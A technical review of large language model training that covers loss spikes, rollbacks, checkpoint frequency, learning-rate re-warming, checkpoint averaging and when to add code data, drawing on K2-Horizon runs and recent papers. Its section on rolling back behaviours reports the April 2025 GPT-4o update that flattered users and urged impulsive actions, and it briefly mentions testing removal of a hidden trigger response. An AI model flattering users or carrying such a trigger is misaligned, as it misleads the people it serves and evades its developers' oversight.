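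The ten-step rule is meant to ignore brief spikes, which are common. Half of the phase-1 episodes that remained in the final 375B run lasted four steps or fewer. But the thresholds are fixed loss values, so they suit only one part of a run. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1, started phase 2 at 1.10 after the data changed, and was still 0.98 at the end of phase 2. With the same thresholds, an ordinary phase-2 step would usually exceed 0.97. The K2 Team notes that the monitor therefore needs retuning when the loss range shifts.

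It would be better to act before a spike, but the K2 Team found little advance warning. They tested the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, as a predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm over the previous ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. Ten steps is so close to the spike that the rise may just be its start. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) suggests watching a separately measured loss instead of the training loss, because rollback rules based on the training loss reacted late and gave frequent false alarms. Those tests used small networks and deliberately induced failures, so they don't show how well the method would work on a run like K2-Horizon's.

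The K2 Team counts a rewind of at most 250 steps as a restart and anything deeper as a rollback, whether the monitor or an engineer triggered it. Restarts were the standard response to a spike. The 375B model also had 40 rollbacks, 29 in phase 1 and 11 in phase 2. Of the 40, 35 followed a spike episode.

| Run | Steps | Spike episodes kept | Spike episodes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
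|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

"Kept" episodes are on the chain of training segments that led to the finished model, and "discarded" episodes are on branches the team abandoned. In phase 1 of the 375B run, 69% of the episodes were on abandoned branches, compared with 35% in phase 2. These shares overstate how many separate problems the rollbacks avoided, because a spike that recurs when the run replays the same steps is counted each time. The finished 375B model's history still contains 154 episodes, so the team did not treat every spike as harmful.

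Spikes also continued late into training. In the six runs that held a constant peak learning rate, counting the two 375B phases separately, between 43% and 67% of the episodes began in the first 40% of the run. In the 0.9B run, whose learning rate followed a cosine decay, 91% of them began that early. The K2 Team suspects that the long period at the peak rate prolonged the instability. The comparison is at best weak evidence for this, because the 0.9B model also differed from the others in size, data and batch size. Mid-training of the 375B model was calmer, with 30 restarts and only three rollbacks, the longest of which went back 1,249 steps.

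### The failures near step 199,555

Near the end of phase 1, around step 199,555, the 375B model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Assigning equal probability to each of the model's 250,624 possible tokens would give a loss of 12.4, so its predictions were briefly worse than random guessing.

The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and failed again in almost the same place. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked by step 199,542. The engineers then rolled back to step 196,000. This replay passed those steps without a spike, as did four later resumes from step 199,500.

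Spikes soon returned, near steps 199,860 and 199,900 and then near step 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past that point only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The first rollback very probably succeeded because going back to step 196,000 changed something that going back to step 199,500 did not, rather than by luck. Before that rollback, one attempt in six got past step 199,542. If that had remained the true chance of success, the probability of five passes in a row would have been about one in 7,800. Six attempts give only a rough estimate, but even if the true chance had been one half, five straight passes would happen only about 3% of the time.

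If the replays used the same batches in the same order, the change must have been in the model and its optimizer. A checkpoint saved 40 steps before a spike already contains the weights and running averages that are about to produce it, so restoring it exactly brings the problem back. Over 3,500 replayed steps, tiny numerical differences have time to grow and move the model to a slightly different state, much as changing one weight at the start of training did in Kwok and colleagues' small networks.

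This is limited path dependence. The last few thousand steps determined whether the model would fail at a certain batch, but the two branches may have been nearly identical otherwise. The evidence is also only one episode in one run, and nobody continued the old branch with a control.

The K2 Team deliberately gave the monitor no guard against resuming endlessly from the same checkpoint. When a run fails repeatedly at one step, the engineers know that the checkpoint is suspect, and a person then decides how far to roll back.

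### What a rollback costs

The 375B model's deepest rollback was 4,217 steps. At about 34 million tokens a step, it rewound about 142 billion tokens, or 2% of the 7.05 trillion in phase 1. A restart rewinds at most 8.4 billion tokens. The 7B model's deepest rollback was 22,124 steps of about 20 million tokens each, or 441 billion tokens, which was also 2% of its run. The developer can use the same text again, but loses the computing time.

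Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a crash, but each save takes time. Suppose each save takes δ, the run saves at intervals of T, and crashes come every M on average. A crash destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is about δ/T + T/(2M), which is smallest when T = √(2δM). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies this to a training run on 504 GPUs that failed about every 56 hours. With saves of about 30 seconds, the best interval is a little under an hour and loses 1.72% of the time. In the last phase, the operators saved every 81.5 minutes, which lost 1.82%. In earlier phases they had saved about a third as often as the formula recommends, and most of the lost time was work destroyed by crashes.

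The formula assumes that the latest checkpoint is good. Developers need older checkpoints if the latest one already contains the cause of a spike or is damaged. The checkpoint at step 196,000 was not due for long-term storage and was available only because the engineers acted before the K2 Team's routine clean-up reached it. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter run had to continue from step 2,909 because a saving error had corrupted the checkpoint at step 3,009.

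Training may not resume exactly, even from an intact checkpoint, if the hardware changes. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling Team at Ant Group reports that before moving the training of a 290-billion-parameter model between types of chip, they checked that the basic operations gave matching results, but the loss curves still diverged. They had to make the whole training software consistent across chips, including how it divided calculations between them and passed gradients back, because errors too small to notice in a unit test accumulated over many steps.

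### Skipping the offending batch

If a run fails repeatedly at the same step, it is natural to suspect the text in that batch. Skipping that text became a common remedy after Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Sakip and colleagues report that PaLM's developers saw about 20 loss spikes, and each time went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that triggered it. The developers of OPT, another large model from that year, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

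Some spikes do come from bad data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. Developers can simply remove such text.

But PaLM's developers also found evidence against bad data as a general explanation: when they replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not recur. In the K2-Horizon runs, the 7B and 32B models saw identical batches at every step, but the detector counted 509 episodes in the 7B run and 105 in the 32B run, including discarded branches, so the batches alone did not determine how often spikes occurred. This comparison can't identify the cause, because the models differed in size and the 7B had twice the 32B's peak learning rate.

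PaLM's test kept the data and changed the model's state. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) did roughly the opposite in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They trained small language models at unusually high learning rates to provoke spikes, skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and returned the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier. The spikes came back within a few steps, which suggests that the model was already unstable and the batch only triggered the failure.

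In one of these spikes, the model had to continue "Command" with "ery" to make "Commandery" in an unremarkable sentence about the commemoration of a war. It put nearly all its probability on an unrelated word-ending and incurred a loss of 610. Assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would have given a loss of about 11. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on the same target fell to 12.7. Nothing in the sentence would have led a filter for bad documents to remove it. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses suppressed the spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

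Adding a learnable scale to the model's normalization layers, which keep activations in a workable range, helped much more. It greatly reduced these fast spikes in all five pairs of otherwise identical runs. Many recent models already have this feature. Chen and colleagues warn that spikes provoked with high learning rates may differ from those that arise naturally in large models. They also went back only one or two steps, while PaLM's developers went back about 100 and the K2 engineers 3,500. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a deep rollback with skipping would fail, or that skipping adds anything to a deep rollback.

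The Ling Team used a milder version. When a wide spike first occurred, their software skipped the update, saved the batch and tried the step again. If the spike persisted, the software lowered the learning rate for that step. The team found this better than doing nothing. They reported no wide spikes after combining it with other stabilizing measures, so it is unclear how much the retries contributed. They also found that a malfunctioning chip could cause a spike, and retrying makes particular sense for hardware faults like this.

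Several developers now change the model or its settings instead of the data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. A loss spike triggers a short automatic rollback, and for a while afterwards the system chooses the subnetworks in advance so that the router and the rest of the model no longer change in sync. *InfiX-V1* reports limiting certain activations partway through the run. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of the run without the limits. In *SOLAR*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small controller to adjust the learning rate during the run. After a severe spike, the weights and optimizer return to the last safe checkpoint, but the controller keeps what it has learned from the failure, so the next attempt differs from the last.

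Some failures build up too slowly for a short rollback to help. Chen and colleagues also studied models that seemed to train normally for most of a long run and then deteriorated permanently. Rounding errors in the output layer had been growing long before the loss rose, so going back a few hundred steps would restore a model with only slightly smaller errors. Computing the output layer at higher precision kept training stable in their small models.

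### Rolling back a behaviour

A rollback could in principle also remove an unwanted trait that a model has picked up, such as flattering its users. The developer would need to know when the trait began to go back far enough without throwing away useful training.

The loss curve is a poor guide to that date. If a new trait raised the loss by 1.0 on one token in every thousand, the average loss would rise by 0.001. That is less than a tenth of the ordinary fluctuation in the 375B run and about a sixtieth of the rise that triggers the spike detector. A trait that the training text encourages would lower the loss instead.

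Engineers who watch only the loss can miss large drops in benchmark scores. At one checkpoint during mid-training of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model, its score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and by about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike at the same time, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. The drop may have been a temporary change in how the model wrote its answers rather than a loss of knowledge.

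Finding when a trait appeared therefore requires a test for it and saved checkpoints to run the test on. If the trait appeared once and then stayed, a developer can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of the run, and repeat. Saving a checkpoint every 5,000 steps would produce about 90 over the 375B model's 450,000 pretraining steps, and about seven tests would narrow the origin to the interval between two checkpoints. The search fails if the trait comes and goes, as those benchmark scores did, or grows so gradually that no single interval contains its start.

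To connect such dates to causes, the Ling Team labels evaluation questions and training text with the same list of abilities. When a score changes unexpectedly after the model has trained on a certain segment of data, they can look in that segment for text labeled with the ability being tested. They use this for abilities like mathematics, but a developer could also label text for flattery or deception if they had a reliable way to recognize them.

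Finding the cause matters more here than with spikes. The K2 engineers could get past a spike by repeating the same steps and ending up in a slightly different state, but if a trait comes from the data, repeating the same steps will probably teach it again. In OLMo-3 7B, for instance, deference to users rose soon after instruction data entered mid-training, so rolling back would help only if the developers then changed that data or how they used it.

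Behavioural rollbacks could also be far deeper. If the 375B model had acquired a trait halfway through phase 1 and nobody had noticed until the end of pretraining, going back would have discarded 345,000 steps, or about 11.6 trillion tokens. This is over three quarters of pretraining, and more than eighty times the deepest rollback the K2 Team made. Rolling back a trait that arises in post-training loses much less training, since the whole of post-training for the 375B model took 13.3 days.

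The best-known withdrawal of a model for its behaviour involved a finished product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and gave users an earlier version. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed the next day and called the earlier version "more balanced", which is a weaker claim than saying it was not sycophantic.

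OpenAI knew which release had introduced the problem and still had the previous one, so nobody had to search through training checkpoints. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company attributed the fault to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, which can reward an answer that pleases at the time. Restoring the old model protected users from the new one but did not correct the training method, which OpenAI said it was revising separately.

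When OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, it may not have rolled back a training run. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's description of post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, and notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. If each update started again from that base, the restored and withdrawn versions were trained separately, and the restored one was not an earlier stage of the other. Switching between them shows that the two releases behaved differently, but not when in training the flattery developed.

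K2-Horizon includes two cases closer to a behavioural correction during development. When the K2 Team applied reinforcement learning on mathematics to a late mid-training checkpoint of the 0.9B model, the variety of its outputs collapsed, so the team changed the recipe to alternate rounds of mathematics and coding. In the 3.7B and 7B models, long training on extended tasks made the models prone to repeating themselves in loops. To correct this, the team kept the existing training and added a brief further stage that used pairs of better and worse continuations drawn from the models' own loops.

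## Restarting the learning rate: from small experiments to a 375B model

A rollback discards recent training. Developers who want to keep that training and still change the model substantially can raise the learning rate instead. The effect depends on the schedule the run has followed.

### Learning-rate schedules

Most schedules begin with a linear warm-up. If the warm-up lasts W steps and the peak rate is η_max, the rate at step t is η_max · t/W. A constant schedule then stays at the peak, and a linear decay lowers the rate by the same amount at every step. A cosine schedule that ends at rate η_min after T steps follows

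ηₜ = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W)))

The learning rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. With a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a final rate a tenth of that, it is about 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through the decay and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ nine tenths of the way through.

A cosine schedule requires the developer to choose the length of the run, T, in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this by holding the peak rate for most of the run and lowering it only when the developer decides to finish. Shang and colleagues call these two schedules the current defaults.

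Raising the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ back to 3 × 10⁻⁴ makes later updates about ten times larger. If the developer also discards Adam's running averages, the scaling of the first few dozen updates changes too.

### Re-warming and replay

By 2023, many large models ended pretraining at about a tenth of their peak learning rate, and it was unclear how best to train them further. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) started with a 410-million-parameter model trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. They then trained it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources.

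The length of the warm-up made almost no difference after 50 billion tokens, although starting directly at the peak caused a brief loss spike. The peak learning rate mattered more. A higher peak lowered the final loss on SlimPajama but raised it on the Pile. Re-warming helped on SlimPajama only in a long continuation. A model kept at its low final rate did best there for the first 100 billion tokens, but the re-warmed models then overtook it, and after 200 billion even a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama was ahead of it.

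*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) compared continued training with retraining from scratch on the old and new data together, which takes more compute. The experiments used models of 405 million and about 10 billion parameters, and added a larger change of data, from the Pile to German web text. Each continuation discarded the optimizer state, re-warmed the learning rate to its original peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then decayed it along a cosine to a tenth of that peak. Replayed text took the place of new text, so replay added no compute.

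| Model and new data | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 10B, SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Retrained on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
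| 405M, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With replay, the continued models had an average loss within 0.02 of the retrained models' average. For a developer who already has the Pile model, continuing takes half as many tokens as retraining in the SlimPajama case and 40% as many in the German case.

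The one large difference that the averages obscure is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would give 25%. The retrained 10B model scored 37.8%, and the continued model with replay scored 28.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited training data caused this gap. They ran each setting only once, so chance could also account for some of it.

To find out how much of the forgetting came from the learning rate itself, they re-warmed the smaller model while still training it on the Pile. The Pile loss rose by as much as 0.1, compared with 0.35 when the new data was SlimPajama. Doubling the peak learning rate increased these rises to 0.2 and 0.45. At both peaks, changing the data added about 0.25 to the rise. Gupta and colleagues, who saw the same effect, suggest that the warm-up pushes the model out of a minimum of the loss, and that the model moves back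 towards the same minimum as the rate falls.

### Avoiding the restart

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) continued training a model for 300 billion tokens after an initial 8 trillion, and found that every schedule that re-warmed the learning rate lowered test accuracy. Decaying directly from the final pretraining rate worked best. But the warm-ups reached at most about one and a half times that final rate, so the experiment did not test a return to the original peak. The continuation was also less than 4% as long as the original run, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' continuations on SlimPajama were as long as the original. The results are compatible if a low rate is best at first but falls behind later, as Gupta and colleagues found.

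Recent projects mostly choose the peak learning rate by experiment. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which adapts Qwen3 models to Portuguese, set peaks at a fraction of the estimated original rate after trial runs of 10,000 steps. In *Replay on Demand*, an early pilot at a smaller batch size favoured 10⁻⁵, but the full 2026 experiments used 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, so a rate that suits one setup may not suit another. *Thomson* (2026) also chooses its rate from pilot runs, then holds it constant before lowering it linearly over the last 20% of the continuation.

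Developers can also avoid restarting the learning rate by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the rate began to fall. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed schedules built for this, with a long constant phase and a short final decay. *CoPeP* (2026) applied the idea to models of protein sequences. Each new dataset gets 100,000 steps, and the rate falls to zero over the last 10,000. When more data arrives, training resumes from the checkpoint before the decay, a planned rollback that discards those 10,000 steps. The schedule did not reduce quality, with a perplexity of 5.43 compared with 5.44 for a cosine schedule.

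A more radical proposal is not to lower the learning rate at all before fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1B and 8B models with several schedules, then chose the best fine-tuning rate for each. The 8B model with a constant rate had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than the best model with decay, but scored 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. The gain was only 0.3 points for the 1B model.

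The effect was larger when mid-training was added. An 8B model that kept a constant learning rate through both stages scored 2.5 points higher after fine-tuning than one whose rate fell during mid-training, although the second model had looked better before fine-tuning. A developer who chooses a schedule by the loss at the end of each stage could therefore choose the wrong one.

### K2-Horizon's change of phase

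The K2 Team held the 375B K2-Horizon model's learning rate at its peak of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ until the end of the first pretraining phase. When the data mixture changed for the second phase, the team kept the weights but discarded the optimizer state, then raised the learning rate back to the same peak over 1,000 steps and held it there.

This differs from the re-warming that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, because the rate in phase 2 was never higher than at the end of phase 1. At the K2 Team's settings, the optimizer's averages take only a few dozen steps to fill, so a 1,000-step warm-up was cautious. It lost roughly as much progress as 500 steps at the full rate would have made, or 0.2% of the phase.

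In the closest small-scale comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a 405-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and reset the optimizer between three samples of the same dataset. The loss jumped at each reset and recovered immediately. However, the test did not also introduce a new data mixture.

In the K2 run, the loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. The phase 2 data had a larger share of web text, so the rise of 0.22 doesn't measure damage to the model. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.5 on code and 1.5 on web text. If the mixture changes from half of each to 30% code and 70% web text, the average loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2 without any change in the model.

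Even the loss at the end of phase 2, which had fallen to 0.98, cannot be compared with the 0.88. To measure the effect of the reset, a researcher would have to run the last phase-1 checkpoint on phase-2 text without updating its weights, then compare its loss with the first losses of phase 2 on the same text. To separate the effect of the optimizer reset from that of the warm-up, the researcher would have to fork the run and keep the optimizer's old averages in one branch.

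### Averaging checkpoints instead of decaying

The K2 Team did not decay the learning rate in either phase of the 375B run. Instead, it averaged the weights of four checkpoints from the end of phase 2 (steps 235,500, 237,000, 238,500 and 240,000) and started mid-training from the result.

At a high constant learning rate, the weights keep overshooting the bottom of a valley in the loss, landing on one side and then the other. Lowering the rate shrinks these swings. Averaging the weights from several points along the path can cancel the swings without further training.

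Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, make the connection exact. Each checkpoint equals the first one, θ₀, minus all the updates since. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be the total updates in the three intervals between four checkpoints. The checkpoints are then θ₀, θ₀ − U₁, θ₀ − U₁ − U₂ and θ₀ − U₁ − U₂ − U₃, and their average is

θ₀ − ¾U₁ − ½U₂ − ¼U₃

The average is the model that would result from applying the same updates at three quarters, one half and one quarter of their size. For the 375B model, this imitates a three-stage decay over the last 4,500 steps, or 1.9% of phase 2. Unequal weights in the average can imitate a cosine or other falling curve.

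The algebra holds for the updates that took place, but a real decay would have produced different updates, because smaller steps take the model to different points, where the gradients differ. Only an experiment can show whether the substitute is good enough.

Tian and colleagues forked a 16.3-billion-parameter model after 10.2 trillion tokens and trained both branches on 400 billion more. They lowered the learning rate in one branch, and in the other they kept it constant and averaged the checkpoints. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks and the decayed one 62.67. The length of training covered by the average mattered more than the number of checkpoints averaged.

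K2-Horizon still used some decay as well as averaging. In the first stage of mid-training, the learning rate rose to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ again, this time over 1,250 steps, and then fell linearly to a tenth of that. The 0.9B model followed the older pattern. Its learning rate fell along a cosine to 8 × 10⁻⁵ during pretraining, then rose to 2 × 10⁻⁴, a quarter of the original peak, in the first main stage of mid-training.

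### Does long training make a network harder to change?

If long training makes a network harder to change, a late correction might fail even at a high learning rate. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams studied warm starts, in which a network continues from weights it has already learned. They found that image classifiers trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it were less accurate on new images than classifiers trained on the full dataset from scratch. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a number below one and adds a little random noise before training continues. Shrinking makes the network less confident without changing most of its answers, so old and new examples influence the next updates more equally.

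In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported a more severe problem, called loss of plasticity. Networks trained on a long sequence of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units preserved their ability to learn. But these networks were far smaller than current language models and their tasks changed abruptly many times, so the result may not carry over to one long run on varied text.

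Gupta and colleagues checked for the same problem in their language model by continuing training from two earlier Pile checkpoints as well as the final one. The earlier checkpoints learned SlimPajama no better than the final one, so the researchers concluded that pretraining had not caused a loss of plasticity that would make the model hard to re-warm.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that long pretraining can make models easier to damage, which is a different problem from resistance to change. After the same instruction tuning, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percentage points lower on instruction following than a checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2 points lower on a set of science questions. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. They also found that adding random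 noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) identifies the falling learning rate as an important cause. Training at a constant rate tends to increase the curvature of the loss until it nears the limit beyond which gradient descent overshoots. That limit rises as the rate falls, so if the rate drops to a tenth, the curvature can grow tenfold. Returning to the old rate would then cause overshooting until the model reached a flatter region, which could explain why re-warming raises the loss even on familiar data. The limit is exact only for plain gradient descent and is more complicated for Adam.

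Rofin and colleagues studied two models trained at a constant learning rate that was later lowered. They estimated curvature from how much small random changes to the weights altered the models' predictions. Curvature stayed level until the learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of the models, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also rose at that point. They describe this evidence as correlational.

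The falling learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, every model ended pretraining at a rate of zero, yet the ones trained for longer were more fragile. But a longer cosine schedule also spends more steps at low rates, so the two explanations may partly overlap. Weight decay also matters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model with three strengths of weight decay at each of three learning rates. At every rate, stronger decay gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

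### Does a high learning rate erase earlier learning?

A high learning rate speeds up forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several rates. At equal loss on the fine-tuning data, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability and their internal activations had moved further from the original, so learning more from the new data doesn't fully explain the extra forgetting.

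In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the new data mattered more than the learning rate. With the same peak learning rate and no replay, loss on the Pile ended 0.27 higher after training on SlimPajama and 1.39 higher after training on German text. Replacing 1% of the German text with text from the Pile cut the 1.39 increase to 0.66 at the same peak learning rate.

After 200 billion tokens of German without replay, the model still predicted the Pile better than a model trained only on German, with a loss of 3.56 compared with 3.97. Some of that advantage may come from general skill in predicting text, since the model had trained on more tokens overall and was slightly better at German too.

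A high learning rate can also erase what the model stored in a weight that gets no gradient from the new data, such as the second weight in the two-weight example. This happens only through weight decay, which shrinks weights in proportion to the learning rate. At a typical decay setting of 0.1, such a weight would keep about 11% of its value over the roughly 132,000 steps of Ibrahim and colleagues' re-warmed SlimPajama runs, compared with 67% at a constant rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Over a 1,000-step correction at the peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, it would lose only 3%.

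These experiments measured loss and test scores, so they do not show how a high learning rate would affect a behavioural trait such as flattery or a hidden response to a trigger. To test this, a researcher could fork a model that has the trait and train the branches on the same corrective text at low and high rates, alongside a control model that never had the trait. The researcher should compare the branches at equal loss on the corrective text, as in Rofin and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the high-rate branch might look more thoroughly corrected only because it had learned more from that text.

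## Adding code and mathematics data early or late

The learning rate affects how much new text changes a model. Developers also choose when to add that text, and most save much of their code and mathematics data for mid-training. If long training makes a network harder to change, that data will help less than it would have earlier.

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) tested this on small models trained from scratch. The models had 70 million to 1 billion weights, and each trained on 128 billion tokens, starting with C4, a collection of filtered web pages. At a chosen point, they replaced a fixed share of the C4 text with specialized text and kept that mixture to the end. A control model continued on C4 alone for the same number of tokens.

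The code mixture contained 20% code and was introduced after 12.6 billion tokens. The mathematics mixture contained 12% mathematics and began after about 42 billion. Three other mixtures, of instructions, general-knowledge questions and better web text, began at about 84 billion. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on small datasets, including 5,000 Python examples and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They measured the loss on new examples of the task, and on held-out C4 text to see how much general ability the model had kept.

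| Model | Fine-tuned on | C4 only: task loss / C4 loss | Specialized mixture: task / C4 | Switch to specialized data alone: task / C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Python | 2.656 / 6.152 | 2.504 / 6.032 | 2.530 / 6.109 |
| 160M | Python | 2.314 / 5.254 | 2.134 / 5.079 | 2.219 / 5.369 |
| 410M | Python | 2.151 / 5.032 | 1.971 / 4.608 | not tested |
| 70M | GSM8K | 1.384 / 6.353 | 1.339 / 6.358 | 1.383 / 6.376 |
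| 160M | GSM8K | 1.163 / 5.308 | 1.114 / 5.230 | 1.159 / 5.326 |
| 410M | GSM8K | 1.043 / 4.952 | 1.004 / 4.872 | not tested |

For the 160M model, the code mixture lowered the Python loss by 0.18, which means the model gave the correct next token about 20% more probability. The model also forgot less general text during fine-tuning. The C4 losses are high partly because the fine-tuning was aggressive, with a peak learning rate for Python of 5 × 10⁻⁴ at this size, above the pretraining peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

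### Why the type of data matters

The benefits were specific to the domain. Adding mathematics to the 160M model's pretraining left its Python loss at 2.332, slightly worse than the control's, and adding instructions made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues explain this with proximity advantage, their measure of how much more closely the mixture resembles the fine-tuning data than C4 does.

The resemblance score uses only token frequencies. It is 0.4 times the cosine similarity of the two sets of frequencies, plus 0.3 times the share of distinct tokens that both contain, plus 0.3 times a similarity based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. C4 scored 0.54 against the Python data and the code mixture scored 0.70, so the code mixture had a proximity advantage of 0.16. Across pairs of mixture and task, the correlation between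 proximity advantage and improvement after fine-tuning was 0.87 for the 70M models and weaker for larger models.

Some of that correlation may come from the training schedule. The code mixture started first and supplied about 23 billion specialized tokens, while the instruction mixture started late and supplied about 2 billion. The models therefore trained on more code than any other specialized data, and code was also the least like C4.

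Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a mixture might reduce forgetting. Let P be the loss on general text, T the loss on the fine-tuning task, θ₀ the weights before fine-tuning and η its learning rate. One step of gradient descent on T changes P by at most −η∇P·∇T + ½Lη²|∇T|², where L limits the curvature of P. If η is small enough, each step also lowers T by at least ½η|∇T|². The squared gradients therefore cannot add up to more than 2(T(θ₀) − T*)/η, where T* is the lowest possible task loss. Summing over K steps gives

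P(θ_K) − P(θ₀) ≤ −η · Σ ∇P·∇T + Lη · (T(θ₀) − T*)

The first term is small when the two gradients point the same way, so that learning the task also helps with general text. The second is small when the model is good at the task before fine-tuning, which the code mixture achieves. This is only an upper limit, so lowering it does not guarantee less forgetting, and the assumptions about curvature may not hold in a large model.

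Keeping C4 in the mixture also beat switching to specialized data alone. The 160M model that switched to pure code ended with a C4 loss of 5.369, worse than the control that had never trained on the code mixture. It also did worse on Python than the model trained on the mixture, despite seeing about 45 billion tokens of code, nearly twice as many. The C4 text in the mixture acts as replay, which may explain the difference. But the switch came at 83 billion tokens and the mixture began at 12.6 billion, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of starting early.

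### Start time and mixture weight

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues kept the share of code at 20% and varied when they introduced it. The 160M model reached a Python loss of 2.205 when code entered at about 12 billion tokens and 2.374 when it entered at 105 billion. The control without code reached 2.382, so adding code late hardly helped. The 70M model did best when code entered at 42 billion tokens rather than at the earliest start. Changing the share of code, which they tried only for starts at 63 and 105 billion tokens, made less difference. They concluded that timing mattered more than the share of code.

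The revised version withdraws that ranking. It tests start times from 12 to 105 billion tokens in combination with code shares from 10% to 80%, on the 70M and 160M models, and finds that the best share depends on the start time. An 80% share gave the lowest Python loss with the earliest start, but did much worse than 10% when the start was at 105 billion tokens. A developer who has missed the early start should therefore add less code.

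Liu and colleagues compared three combinations of start time and share to test whether a larger share could make up for a later start. The latest start with the largest share gave a worse loss than the earliest start with the smallest share. The last two columns are calculated from each run's length and cosine schedule.

| Code enters at | Share of code | Code tokens seen | Average learning rate from then on |
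|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The late model was trained on about 50% more code than the early one, so a shortage of code cannot explain its worse result. But it was trained on that code at a third of the average learning rate.

### A plasticity window or a learning-rate window?

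Liu and colleagues suggest that the late models may have lacked the plasticity to adapt to a large amount of code. On this view, a network can adapt substantially to a new kind of text only early in training. In their conference poster, they advise introducing fine-tuning data earlier when it is less like the pretraining data.

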